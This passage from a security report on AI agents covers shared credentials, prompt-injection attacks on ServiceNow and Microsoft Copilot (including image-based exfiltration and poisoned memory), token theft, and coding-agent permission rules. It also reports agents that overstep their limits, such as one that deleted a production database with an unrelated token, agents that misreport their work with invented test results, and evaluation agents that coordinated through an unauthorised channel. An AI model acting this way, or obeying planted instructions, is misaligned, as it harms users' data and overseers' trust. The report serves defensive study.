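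BeyondTrust also advises against attaching a role if the code doesn't need AWS. This advice is probably more durable, because the second flaw got past the first patch but would have exposed no credentials where there was no role.

### Agents that pass work to other agents

The AgentCore roles unintentionally let one agent call another, while ServiceNow, which sells software for support tickets and other internal work, built this in as a feature. For example, one agent might read a ticket, a second might look up the customer's records and a third might update the system.

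AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a late-2025 test by Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, which sells security for business platforms. Costello added a line to a support ticket telling any AI agent that read it to email him data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read the ticket had a simple job, such as sorting tickets into categories, but it followed the instruction by calling on one agent that could read customer records and another that could send email.

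Willison's three conditions for data theft were all present in this test, but in different agents. The first agent read text from an attacker, the second had access to private data and the third could send it out. According to Help Net Security, the AWS and SANS specialists recommend that no single component meet all three conditions. Each ServiceNow agent might have passed that check on its own. If agents can call each other, a company has to apply the rule to the whole group.

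These agents ran with the permissions of whoever triggered them, often an administrator, rather than on credentials of their own. Costello's line could therefore make the agents do things that a ticket's author had no right to do, once someone with greater rights set them to work on the ticket.

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but as of early 2026 the feature was still on by default. The design is reasonable in that several specialised agents can each have narrower access than one agent that does everything. But that benefit largely disappears if a ticket can get any of them to use the others' access.

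Costello argues that customers should have to turn the feature on, and that only a human check would really fix the problem. The second claim seems too strong, because a company could also prevent the agents that read tickets from calling the agent that sends email. The company would lose some automation, but probably less than if a person had to approve every exchange.

This problem is probably not unique to ServiceNow. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks and found some that could pass tasks to agents with different credentials. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) explains that the first agent then receives results obtained with the second agent's permissions, without being given those permissions itself. A reviewer who looks only at the first agent's role will find nothing wrong.

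Agents can also start working together without anyone planning it. The same article covers an investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to run in isolation during OpenAI's hacking evaluations found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. Agents in a hacking test are a poor guide to how often a support agent would do anything similar, but the case suggests that a company shouldn't rely on agents staying separate just because it set them up separately.

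### Passing the user's identity through the agent

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs call for fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). A shared agent can't meet this standard with a fixed credential, because the right level of access changes with each user. It can instead pass on the user's identity, as AWS's token exchange does, and let the service that holds the data decide whether to grant access. In the Sales and Finance example, the company's identity provider, such as Amazon Cognito, Microsoft Entra ID or Okta, adds the employee's department to the token she gets when she signs in. AgentCore checks the token before the agent runs and can refuse her access. If she is allowed through, the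 agent passes on her authorisation details each time it needs data.

If the salesperson now asks again why her customer hasn't renewed, the agent may still request the payment records, but the database returns only records that belong to Sales. The disputed invoices never reach the model, so it can't reveal them. AWS describes the agent in this design as "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". The database enforces the access limits, so they hold even if a planted instruction or a programming error causes the agent to request the payment records.

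The protection varies with the service. In AWS's example, the DynamoDB database separates records by department, so a salesperson can still see the records of every colleague in Sales. Salesforce can apply its sharing rules to each individual. Protection is weakest for document collections in Bedrock Knowledge Bases, where the search uses document labels to select those for the right department. Help Net Security reports AWS's warning that this filter works at the application layer. A programmer who forgets the filter, or a clerk who mislabels a document, can therefore undo the protection. For stricter separation, AWS recommends a separate knowledge base for each group, with its own access policy.

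Passing on the user's identity limits an agent's access to data only if the agent has no other way to reach that data. The AWS engineers who describe the method conclude that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries", but an agent on AgentCore still has its execution role, and Zenity used a prompt to obtain the credentials of such a role. If the role can read the whole customer database, an attacker can ignore the user's token and use the role. A company that passes on its users' identities must also remove the role's own access to the data.

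AWS's method also offers limited protection against planted instructions. It passes on only the identity of the user who makes the request, so the agent has that user's rights even when it follows an instruction someone else wrote. The ServiceNow agents already worked with the rights of the person who triggered them, which helped little when that person was an administrator. David C's rule, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing, would have stopped the instruction in Costello's ticket.

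The identity passed to each service also has to be reliable. Costello's team found another flaw in ServiceNow, since fixed, that made it easy to impersonate an account holder using only their email address. If an impostor passes the first check, each later service will apply its rules as if the impostor were the account holder.

An agent's memory can also bypass access checks. The database checks the user's rights when the agent retrieves a record, but not when the agent recalls it from memory a week later. If Finance and Sales share an agent with a single memory, the agent might save an answer it gave a Finance employee about disputed invoices and later repeat it to a salesperson. To prevent this, the company has to keep a separate memory for each user, or at least for each group with the same rights.

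All of this is easier inside one provider's cloud. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large companies will have agents across different clouds, business applications and models, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved how to govern them together. Each system has to pass the user's identity to the next. An older application that recognises only one shared account can't apply rules to individual users, whatever token the agent sends.

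### Agents with no user present

No user signs in to start a nightly data job, so the agent has no user identity to pass on. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity on Amazon ECS* describes how AgentCore handles a service that needs a user's consent. If it has no valid token, it asks the user to authorise access and ties the authorisation to her session. When there is no user to ask, the agent must use its own credential or a token that someone authorised earlier. Such a token gives the agent standing access in the name of a person who may not know the agent is running.

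An agent that starts when a message arrives may have no user whose permissions it can inherit. If a customer's email sets off a refund agent, for example, the customer has no account in the company's internal systems. The company could restrict the agent to records that match the sender's address, but senders can forge addresses. The agent will probably use its own credential while processing text from a stranger.

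Many of these agents also stay available long after people stop using them. Arrakis found that about 76% of the enabled agents it examined had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, according to Help Net Security. Some may have been waiting for a quarterly job. But outsiders could still start about a quarter of the idle agents, or roughly 19% of all the enabled agents, through a web address that didn't verify who was calling. Each of those agents still had its stored access. Arrakis is a security vendor and drew the figures from its own customers, so other companies may have more or fewer such agents.

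When an agent has no user, the company has to limit the agent's own access instead. One way is to give it credentials that cover a single task. *Sandboxed to Compromised*, from Sonrai Security, another security vendor, suggests putting predictable work into fixed functions that the agent can call. A nightly reporting agent might call a function that returns yesterday's order totals, with no right to query the order database itself. An attacker who took over the agent would then get the totals but not the customers' names and addresses. This works well for a nightly report, which needs the same data every time. It is much harder for an agent that investigates faults in production, because nobody knows beforehand which systems it will have to look at.

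## What can go wrong when a productivity agent is connected to mail and files?

A productivity agent usually works for one person and can open only what that person can, so it avoids much of the risk of a shared credential. But anyone can email that person, and a mail assistant has to read strangers' messages to be of much use, unlike a nightly reporting agent, which may never process text from a stranger.

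### How do strangers' words get in, and how does data get out?

Straiker's *The Enterprise's Quiet Failure Mode* says that productivity agents process untrusted outside content "as a core function". Emails can carry planted instructions, and so can calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages.

Only a company's employees can use its Microsoft 365 Copilot, but outsiders can get text to the model by emailing them, as Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches her mailbox, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the text the model receives. If she asks about travel expenses, Copilot may retrieve a stranger's email that mentions them along with the finance department's policy, even if she has never opened the email.

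The connectors that bring this text in can often send data out too. An agent that can read mail can often send it, one that can open shared files may be able to share them with new people, and one that follows a chat channel may be able to post there. The user has authorised all of these actions, so the connected service would normally accept them. Straiker, which sells protection for agents, reports that 91% of its successful attacks on productivity agents ended in silent data theft.

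Data can also leave without the agent sending a message. When an assistant's answer includes an image, the browser requests it from a web address. If a planted instruction has made the model put confidential text into that address, whoever runs the server receives the text with the request. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by an independent security researcher, notes that Copilot meets two of Willison's three conditions by default, because it reads private data and untrusted content. He thinks vendors can realistically enforce limits only on the third, a way to send data out, which is why most defences focus on it.

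### How much access does "summarise my inbox" need?

A user who asks for a summary of her inbox wants the agent only to read messages. Google's gmail.readonly scope and Microsoft's Mail.Read scope are meant for this. Nylas, which sells software for connecting applications to mailboxes, recommends read-only access for sorting and searching mail, and broader scopes for agents that send replies or file messages. According to Straiker, however, the permissions a user grants for summaries typically include full mailbox access.

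The table compares four Gmail scopes, using the descriptions published by Google and EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference*, the documentation of another mail-connection product.

| Gmail scope | Read messages | Send messages | Move messages to the trash | Delete messages permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **gmail.readonly** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **gmail.send** | No | Yes | No | No |
| **gmail.modify** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
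| **Full mailbox** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent needs only the access in the first row to summarize mail. With gmail.modify, it can also send email to the user's customers in her name and move their replies to the trash. Google tells developers to request the full-mailbox scope only if their application has to delete mail immediately and permanently, because narrower scopes cover everything else.

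Users often have little say in what an agent can access, because the software's maker decides which scopes to request. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a thread on the support forum of the automation tool n8n, a user had set up his Google project for read-only access but could not sign in without granting more. n8n's built-in Gmail connection also requested gmail.modify and gmail.compose, which covers drafts and sending. Other users told him to build a custom connection. One thread doesn't show how common this problem is, but few office workers would have got as far as setting up a Google project.

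Makers also have limited reason to request less access. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts gmail.readonly in the same restricted category as gmail.modify, so a maker that needs to read mail probably saves little by requesting read-only access. This weakens Nylas's argument that makers can save money by requesting read-only access where it is enough, because scopes such as gmail.modify trigger a security assessment.

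Even the read-only scope gives an agent access to far more mail than it needs. The purchasing manager in the earlier invented example has 60,000 messages, and a summary of this morning's mail might need 40 of them. None of the four scopes can limit access to this morning's mail or to mail from colleagues. Google has a narrower scope for Gmail add-ons, which lets them view messages only while the add-on is running. An assistant that prepares a summary before its user wakes up can't use that scope.

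Narrowing the agent's scope mainly prevents it from impersonating its user or deleting her mail. It protects less against data theft, because an agent with read-only access may still be able to send data out by loading an image from an attacker's server.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot from EchoLeak to ReLeak

Researchers have repeatedly shown how an outsider could get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The first widely known case was EchoLeak, which Ravia's team at Aim Labs, a security company's research group, reported to Microsoft in January 2025. EchoLeak is no longer a current threat, but later cases followed the same pattern.

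EchoLeak began with an email from outside the company that contained a planted instruction. The instruction took effect when an employee asked Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email, even if she hadn't opened it, clicked on anything or approved anything. It could then make Copilot take data from the rest of the conversation, including earlier chat messages and any mail, files or Teams chats that Copilot had retrieved. The data left in a request for an image. Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved addresses, but one of its own services on the list would fetch content from elsewhere, and that service passed the data to the attacker's server.

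Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that an outsider's text made the model use data the outsider had no right to see. The term is unrelated to OAuth scopes. He writes that, to his team's knowledge, neither an administrator setting nor a change in user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Microsoft confirmed that the attack had affected no customers. Willison (2025) wrote on 11 June that the flaw had been fixed and that he had already seen the same kind of attack in a dozen products.

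SearchLeak, which the data security company Varonis found in 2026, required the user to click one link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the link led to Microsoft's own site, so tools that filter suspicious links would not normally stop it. Copilot treated part of the link as a prompt when it should have treated it only as a search query. The attacker's instruction therefore arrived as if the user had typed it, and the attacker didn't need to pass off a document as a request. Even a model that perfectly tracked the tags in Ye and colleagues' experiment would presumably have followed the instruction.

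Copilot could then search everything the user could access, including mail, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. The data again left in an image request, this time through Bing, which was on the approved list and fetched the attacker's address itself. Mailboxes also receive login codes and password reset links, so an attacker who can read a user's mail may be able to take over the user's other accounts.

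Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) lists SearchLeak as fully fixed and not exploited. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10. The standard scoring formula gives a lower score when the victim has to do something and when the attacker can read data but not change it. The score doesn't account for what an attacker could do afterwards with a stolen login code.

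ReLeak returned to email. The EchoLeak researchers, who now work for Cato Networks, published it on 3 December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an outsider's email could once again make Copilot retrieve an employee's mail and documents during a normal request, with no click and no approval. The researchers used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, and found three ways for the data to leave:

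- an image address that Bing fetched;
- a link inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that Copilot had created, which Microsoft's background systems then opened;
- Copilot's code interpreter, which could contact an outside server although Microsoft had meant to isolate it from the network.

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the document route could work even after the chat had ended. Microsoft's documentation said that the interpreter blocked outgoing traffic, so a careful customer would have assumed that this block was enforced.

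Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the interpreter on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The researchers knew of no affected customers.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry point** | An outsider's email | A link to Microsoft's own site | An outsider's email |
| **What the user had to do** | Use Copilot as usual | Click once | Use Copilot as usual |
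| **Data within reach** | The chat, and any mail, files and Teams chats retrieved for it | Mail, calendar and files open to the user | Mail, documents and other data open to the user |
| **Way out** | Image request through an approved Microsoft service | Image request through Bing | Image request through Bing; link in a generated document; code interpreter |
| **Repair in place** | By 11 June 2025 | By 4 June 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

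### Why doesn't closing one route end the problem?

Data leaked through Bing in both SearchLeak and ReLeak. Cato reported ReLeak less than three months after Microsoft announced that it had repaired SearchLeak. Microsoft hasn't yet published the full record of the later Bing flaw, so the two flaws may have had different causes. Either way, each repair closed only one particular route, and the model could still follow a stranger's instruction.

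An attacker needs only one route that works. Suppose an assistant has ten features that can cause a request to an outside server, and each has an independent 5% chance of an unknown flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Fully securing one feature lowers this only to 37%, while adding five to the original ten raises it to 54%. The numbers are invented, but the Cato researchers have roughly this worry. They expect attackers to be able to exploit the same weakness through more routes as Copilot gains more ways to act.

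Lists of approved addresses are a weak defence for a similar reason. If an approved service fetches addresses supplied by others, the list effectively approves the whole internet. The Embrace The Red researcher found another way to get data out of Copilot, a flaw Microsoft fixed on 5 March 2026, between EchoLeak and ReLeak. He noticed that Copilot's list varied between Word, Excel and other applications, and was often very permissive.

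He recommends a method that Google and OpenAI use, in which the assistant automatically opens only public addresses that a search engine has already indexed. An address containing freshly stolen text is new, so it won't be in the index. He says small amounts of data can still leak, but the method covers every feature that opens links, including ones nobody has examined yet. It would not have helped with the code interpreter, which needed the network isolation that Microsoft had promised.

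Copilot's history doesn't show that it is less safe than its rivals. The makers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT have all had to fix leaks through images since 2023, and Copilot's wide use attracts many researchers. All the Copilot cases here are demonstrations, most of them by companies that sell protection against such attacks. The lack of known victims is somewhat reassuring, but a customer could easily have missed a real theft because a request from an employee's browser to Bing looks ordinary.

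### Instructions that stay in an assistant's memory

Closing a conversation normally removes a planted instruction, at least until the assistant retrieves the same email again. But an assistant with long-term memory can store the instruction and follow it in later conversations that don't include the original email or web page.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes such a flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, hidden text on the page could add an instruction to Copilot's memory, while the user received a normal summary. In one test, the planted memory led Copilot to describe a known software vulnerability as harmless. Such advice can do damage without any data leaving, so defences on the outbound routes don't help.

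Changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device did not remove the instruction. These steps control who can get into the account, but they don't change what the assistant has stored. Varonis writes that the instruction persists "forever", although the user can delete it in the memory settings. United Nations University calls a manual review and reset the only reliable remedy, and notes that most users never do this.

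CoSnitch also included a link that, with one click, could make Copilot search the user's connected apps and send out what it found. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that these connections let the researchers get passwords from the user's Gmail, files from her Drive and events from her calendar, in addition to what she had shared with Copilot itself. An employee who connects a work account to a personal assistant therefore exposes company data through a product that her employer doesn't manage.

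Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited it in those eight months.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, had a similar weakness. Its memory is on by default, and the Embrace The Red researcher showed that a shared document could plant an instruction in it. From then on, whenever the user pasted a password or code into any conversation, Copilot sent it to the researcher's server. Microsoft told him in December 2025 that it had fixed the problem.

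A fix that blocks new entries may not remove old ones, and a company may struggle to tell whether it has any. As of April 2026, Microsoft's documentation stated that the audit log doesn't record memory actions. The user sees a small, easily missed "Memory updated" notice under her prompt. The researcher suggests that an assistant should save a memory automatically only when the user has clearly asked for it, and otherwise propose the entry and let her decide. This seems sensible, since few people want an assistant to save memories based on instructions in a stranger's document.

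### Theft of the tokens themselves

An attacker who steals an agent's OAuth tokens doesn't need to plant an instruction, because the tokens work without the model. Unlike the Copilot cases, the theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 was a real attack by criminals. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. It isn't a typical office assistant, but customers had connected it to their Salesforce databases, and in some cases to their mail, with the same kind of token.

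The break-in started at Salesloft rather than at any of its customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's statement that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' connected systems. The Record reports the same sequence from the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm.

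According to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce databases from 8 August to at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People paste such credentials into support cases, so an attacker who gets into one system can gain access to several. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft had potentially affected more than 700 organisations.

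On 9 August, the attackers also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in what Google describes as a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts that users or administrators had connected to Drift. An integration with access to every mailbox in the company would have done far more damage.

At first, Salesloft indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce tokens. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the email tokens had been stolen and revoked those too, so they seem to have stayed valid for 19 days after the attackers used them. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

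EchoLeak required an email to each victim, and Copilot's filters might have caught it. The Drift attackers got tokens for hundreds of customers from one break-in. With those tokens they could bypass the agent, as Zenity's researchers did with an execution role's credentials. The tokens' scopes still limited the attackers' access, and the customers' own systems still kept records. The attackers deleted their query jobs in Salesforce, but the logs remained.

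### Why can a token survive a new password?

People usually respond to a stolen login by changing the password, but this may leave a stolen token valid. A refresh token works without the password, so changing the password stops it only if the issuing service is set to revoke the token when the password changes.

When a user changes her password, Google revokes the access of an application with mail scopes, and she has to sign in again to restore it, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. Winser and Chun, who described the policy for Google before it took effect, explained that it also applies to an application with several scopes if at least one is for mail. An assistant with access to both mail and the calendar would therefore lose both. A token for the calendar alone stays valid, according to Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes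 aren't turning invalid*.

Google also exempts applications built on Apps Script, its tool for automating office tasks, from the rule. Winser and Chun listed applications installed through Google's marketplace for businesses as another exception, although Google may have changed this since. If that exception still applies, an assistant that an administrator has installed for the whole company could keep reading an employee's mail after she changes her password.

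Changing a password also affects only the service it belongs to. A Drift customer could have changed every employee's Google password on 9 August without affecting the tokens issued by Salesforce, which the customer would have had to revoke in Salesforce.

### Deleted files and changed mailbox rules

A productivity agent can do serious damage without leaking anything. Straiker describes a demonstration against Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, in which one harmless-looking email led the agent to wipe a Google Drive without the user clicking on anything.

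The damage from such a deletion depends partly on the agent's scopes. If a hijacked mail assistant has gmail.modify, it can move the purchasing manager's 60,000 messages to the trash, where she can recover them if she notices in time. With the full-mailbox scope, it can delete them permanently. On a shared drive, a deletion could also affect colleagues who have never used the agent.

Changes to mailbox rules are harder to notice than missing files. An attacker might have the agent create a rule that forwards invoices to an outside address, or one that hides replies from the bank. The mail service applies the rule to each new message, so the forwarding can continue after the company revokes the agent's token. Straiker also lists recurring calendar events and automated workflows among the changes that could give an attacker a lasting foothold.

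Google has separate scopes for managing mailbox settings, so an agent with only gmail.modify should not be able to create a forwarding rule. But a user who accepts many permissions at once during installation may also grant the settings scopes, without realizing that asking for a summary could lead the agent to create such a rule.

Some of these accidents happen without an attacker. Straiker describes cases where a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox and the agent goes on to send, share or delete things, because nothing requires it to ask first. An approval step could catch this, but for a simple summary, limiting the agent's permission scope is enough. If the agent has only the gmail.readonly scope and tries to delete a message, Gmail rejects the request.

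## What can go wrong when a coding agent has a shell and a filesystem?

A coding agent's main tool is the shell, a program that takes typed commands and starts other programs. The shell accepts any command the developer could type herself, and her laptop has no equivalent of the Gmail scopes that limit a mail assistant. One command can read a stored key, contact a server, install a package or overwrite a project's shared history.

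A command that looks routine can also do several of these things. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a project containing a malicious dependency, a package of other people's code that the project relies on. The developer and the agent both see an ordinary build, but the build command runs a script supplied with the package. The script reads the SSH key the developer uses to log in to remote servers and changes her shell settings.

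Removing the shell would make a coding agent safer, but the shell is the tool it needs most. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and a shell as its only tool, yet it scores in the same range on a standard bug-fixing benchmark as harnesses a thousand times larger. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps.

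### What untrusted text does a coding agent read?

The developer chooses the project and starts the agent, so a coding agent may seem less exposed to strangers than a mail assistant. But strangers may have written most of what it reads:

- project files, including instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md;
- issues and comments, which anyone with an account can usually post on a public project;
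- dependencies, with their code, documentation and error messages;
- tool output, such as test logs, web pages and replies from MCP servers.

Instruction files are especially useful to an attacker. According to *The New .env*, by the security vendor Radware, agents read these files at the start of every session, so anyone who can edit one can give instructions to every agent that opens the project. Radware also found that developers leave passwords and keys in these files, and the harness then passes those secrets to the model.

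Some project files take effect without the model reading them, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not stop them. For example, a Claude Code project can include hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points. In a demonstration, Check Point Research opened a project and answered yes to the usual question about whether to proceed. A hook in the project's settings immediately started the Calculator app without a further prompt.

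Attackers have also used coding agents after getting onto a machine some other way. Docker, which sells sandboxes, describes an attack called s1ngularity, in which criminals published malicious packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The packages searched developers' machines for keys and tokens. They also looked for an installed coding agent and prompted it to do the same search, with its permission prompts turned off.

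### How does a harness decide which commands to run?

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has three kinds of rule for tool calls. An allow rule lets a call run without approval, an ask rule makes Claude Code prompt the developer for approval, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If one rule allows every command for the version-control program Git and another denies pushing code to a server, Claude Code blocks the push.

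Anthropic allows these rules in the developer's own settings, the project's shared settings, a local file for one copy of the project, or managed settings that an organisation deploys. Deny rules always take precedence, so a project's settings can't allow something the organisation has banned.

In Anthropic's kit for building agents on the same software, a tool call passes through hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and finally a function that the application supplies. The permission mode affects only calls that no deny or ask rule has caught, so the developer's explicit deny and ask rules still apply even in auto mode.

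Claude Code enforces the rules itself, so they hold even if a planted instruction changes what the model tries to do.

A permission rule can match only the text of a command, but the harm depends on what the program does once it starts. One of Anthropic's sample settings files for Claude Code allows the agent to run the project's tests, but denies reading the project's secrets folder and using a common download program. Claude Code blocks the agent's request to open a file in that folder, but the test command still matches the allow rule even if a test script opens the same file or contacts a server in some other way.

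Zhong and colleagues compared the default protections in six harnesses, and the table shows how much they vary. "Outside files" are files outside the project folder. The first two columns cover only each harness's built-in file tools, because shell commands bypass the policies on those tools.

| Harness | Project files | Outside files | Built-in rules for shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
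|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
| **Codex CLI** | Allows access | Asks before reading; blocks writing | 120 | On, but can ask to run a command outside it |
| **OpenCode** | Allows access | Asks | 10 | None |
| **Gemini CLI** | Asks before writing | Blocks access | 75 | Optional |
| **Cursor** | Allows access | Allows access | None | On, but can ask to run a command outside it |
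| **VS Code Copilot** | Asks before writing | Blocks access | 122 | Optional |

Makers change these defaults often, and Claude Code's move to auto mode has already made its row somewhat out of date. More rules don't necessarily make an agent safer, because many different commands can delete a file and a list of forbidden ones will probably miss some.

### How do agents destroy files by accident?

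Most reported incidents involve no attacker. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Prompt injection contributed to 21 of them. In 130, the model took an action that didn't match what the user wanted. People are more likely to report a dramatic loss than a small one, so the reports illustrate how agents go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

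Some small errors had large effects. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which the shell also uses as shorthand for the user's home directory. Because the agent didn't mark the character as part of a name, the shell deleted the home directory. In other cases, the agent misjudged the task. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

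Written instructions gave limited protection. The model failed to follow them in 56 reports, and in 28 of those it was no longer receiving the instruction. A long session can outgrow the amount of text a model can process. The harness then condenses the earlier part and can drop a rule the user gave at the start, so even a better model could not follow it.

Of the 290 reports, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting files was the most common kind of damage, at 44%, ahead of deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. In 42% of these cases the harm reached beyond the project. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover.

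The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%. So a developer who relies on the agent's closing summary may learn of the damage much later. The damage may also happen too quickly for her to step in. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

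### Which credential let an agent delete a production database?

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the rental companies lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

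Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, an action that required a token.

A coding agent found an access token in a file that had nothing to do with its task, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account, including the live database. The agent mistook the database's storage volume for part of the staging environment and used the token to delete it. Railway did not ask for confirmation.

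Crane said that he had no idea the token could delete anything and would never have stored it otherwise. Railway also offered tokens restricted to one workspace or one project. But Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token. Crane and Railway both seem partly to blame. A token restricted to the staging project could not have deleted the live database, whatever the agent guessed.

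The backups also seemed to be gone, because Railway stored them with the volume they protected. More than 30 hours later, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything, and his customers were rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. His best remaining copy was three months old. Railway eventually recovered the data. It keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

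News reports focused on the agent's written "confession" that listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to Crane's question. But it does show that the harness had given the model a rule against destructive commands, and that the rule didn't prevent the deletion.

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, deleted them immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to the API. This is probably the most useful fix, because it also protects against mistakes by scripts and tired employees. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens for chosen projects and a fixed set of tools. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, or bypass the MCP server with an old token left on the laptop,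 so his claim that an agent can't go rogue through the server is too strong.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a similar case from July, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

### How do secrets end up in a settings file?

A developer can also expose a key or password by permanently approving a command that Claude Code asks to run. According to Lakera, which sells security for AI systems, Claude Code then writes the exact command to a settings file in the project folder so that it won't ask again. If the command contained a database password, the file now contains it too, and the developer may publish the file with the rest of her project.

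Apiiro, an application security company, searched GitHub for public copies of this file and published its results in November 2026. It found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. Copies in 1,994 of those repositories, about 2%, exposed 2,539 secrets, including an administrator's cloud key at a database vendor and the owner password of a medical-records database. Most of the repositories belonged to individuals, but Apiiro also counted 63 affected organisations.

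Lakera had earlier searched npm packages for the same file. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages included it and 33 of those files held live credentials. That is about one file in 13, higher than the rate Apiiro found, but the two companies searched different places and may have counted secrets differently.

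Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that Claude Code automatically tells Git to ignore the file when it creates one, so people must have created and committed these copies by hand. Apiiro's findings don't fit this very well, because Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets, or 49%. (Cybernews doesn't explain why this total is lower than 1,994.) The ignore rule is also stored in the developer's personal Git settings rather than in the project, so it doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine.

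Cherny advises developers to use auto mode so they don't have to maintain lists of approved commands. This should reduce new entries, but it doesn't remove old ones. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and deployment notes. Scanners that search code for leaked keys often miss these secrets because they look for the distinctive formats of known keys, and a password inside a command can be an ordinary word.

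Deleting a published secret is rarely enough, because copies of the project and its history may still contain it, and someone may use it before it is deleted. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes how Stony Brook University researchers planted decoy keys in 300 public Docker images (packaged copies of software). In the first 100 images, a bot first used the AWS key a median of 51 seconds after publication, and bots had tried all of the keys within 15 minutes. Bots may search GitHub at a different speed, but a developer should assume that someone else already has any published key, and replace it.

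The researchers also planted OpenAI and Anthropic API keys. Bots or their customers emptied the accounts behind the unrestricted keys, but nobody ran a model with the restricted ones.

### Why does a build server's token matter more than its files?

A build server automatically tests and packages code when someone changes a project. Teams also run coding agents there, for example to sort new bug reports or find duplicates. On a public project, a stranger can write the report that the agent reads, and no developer is there to question what the agent does next.

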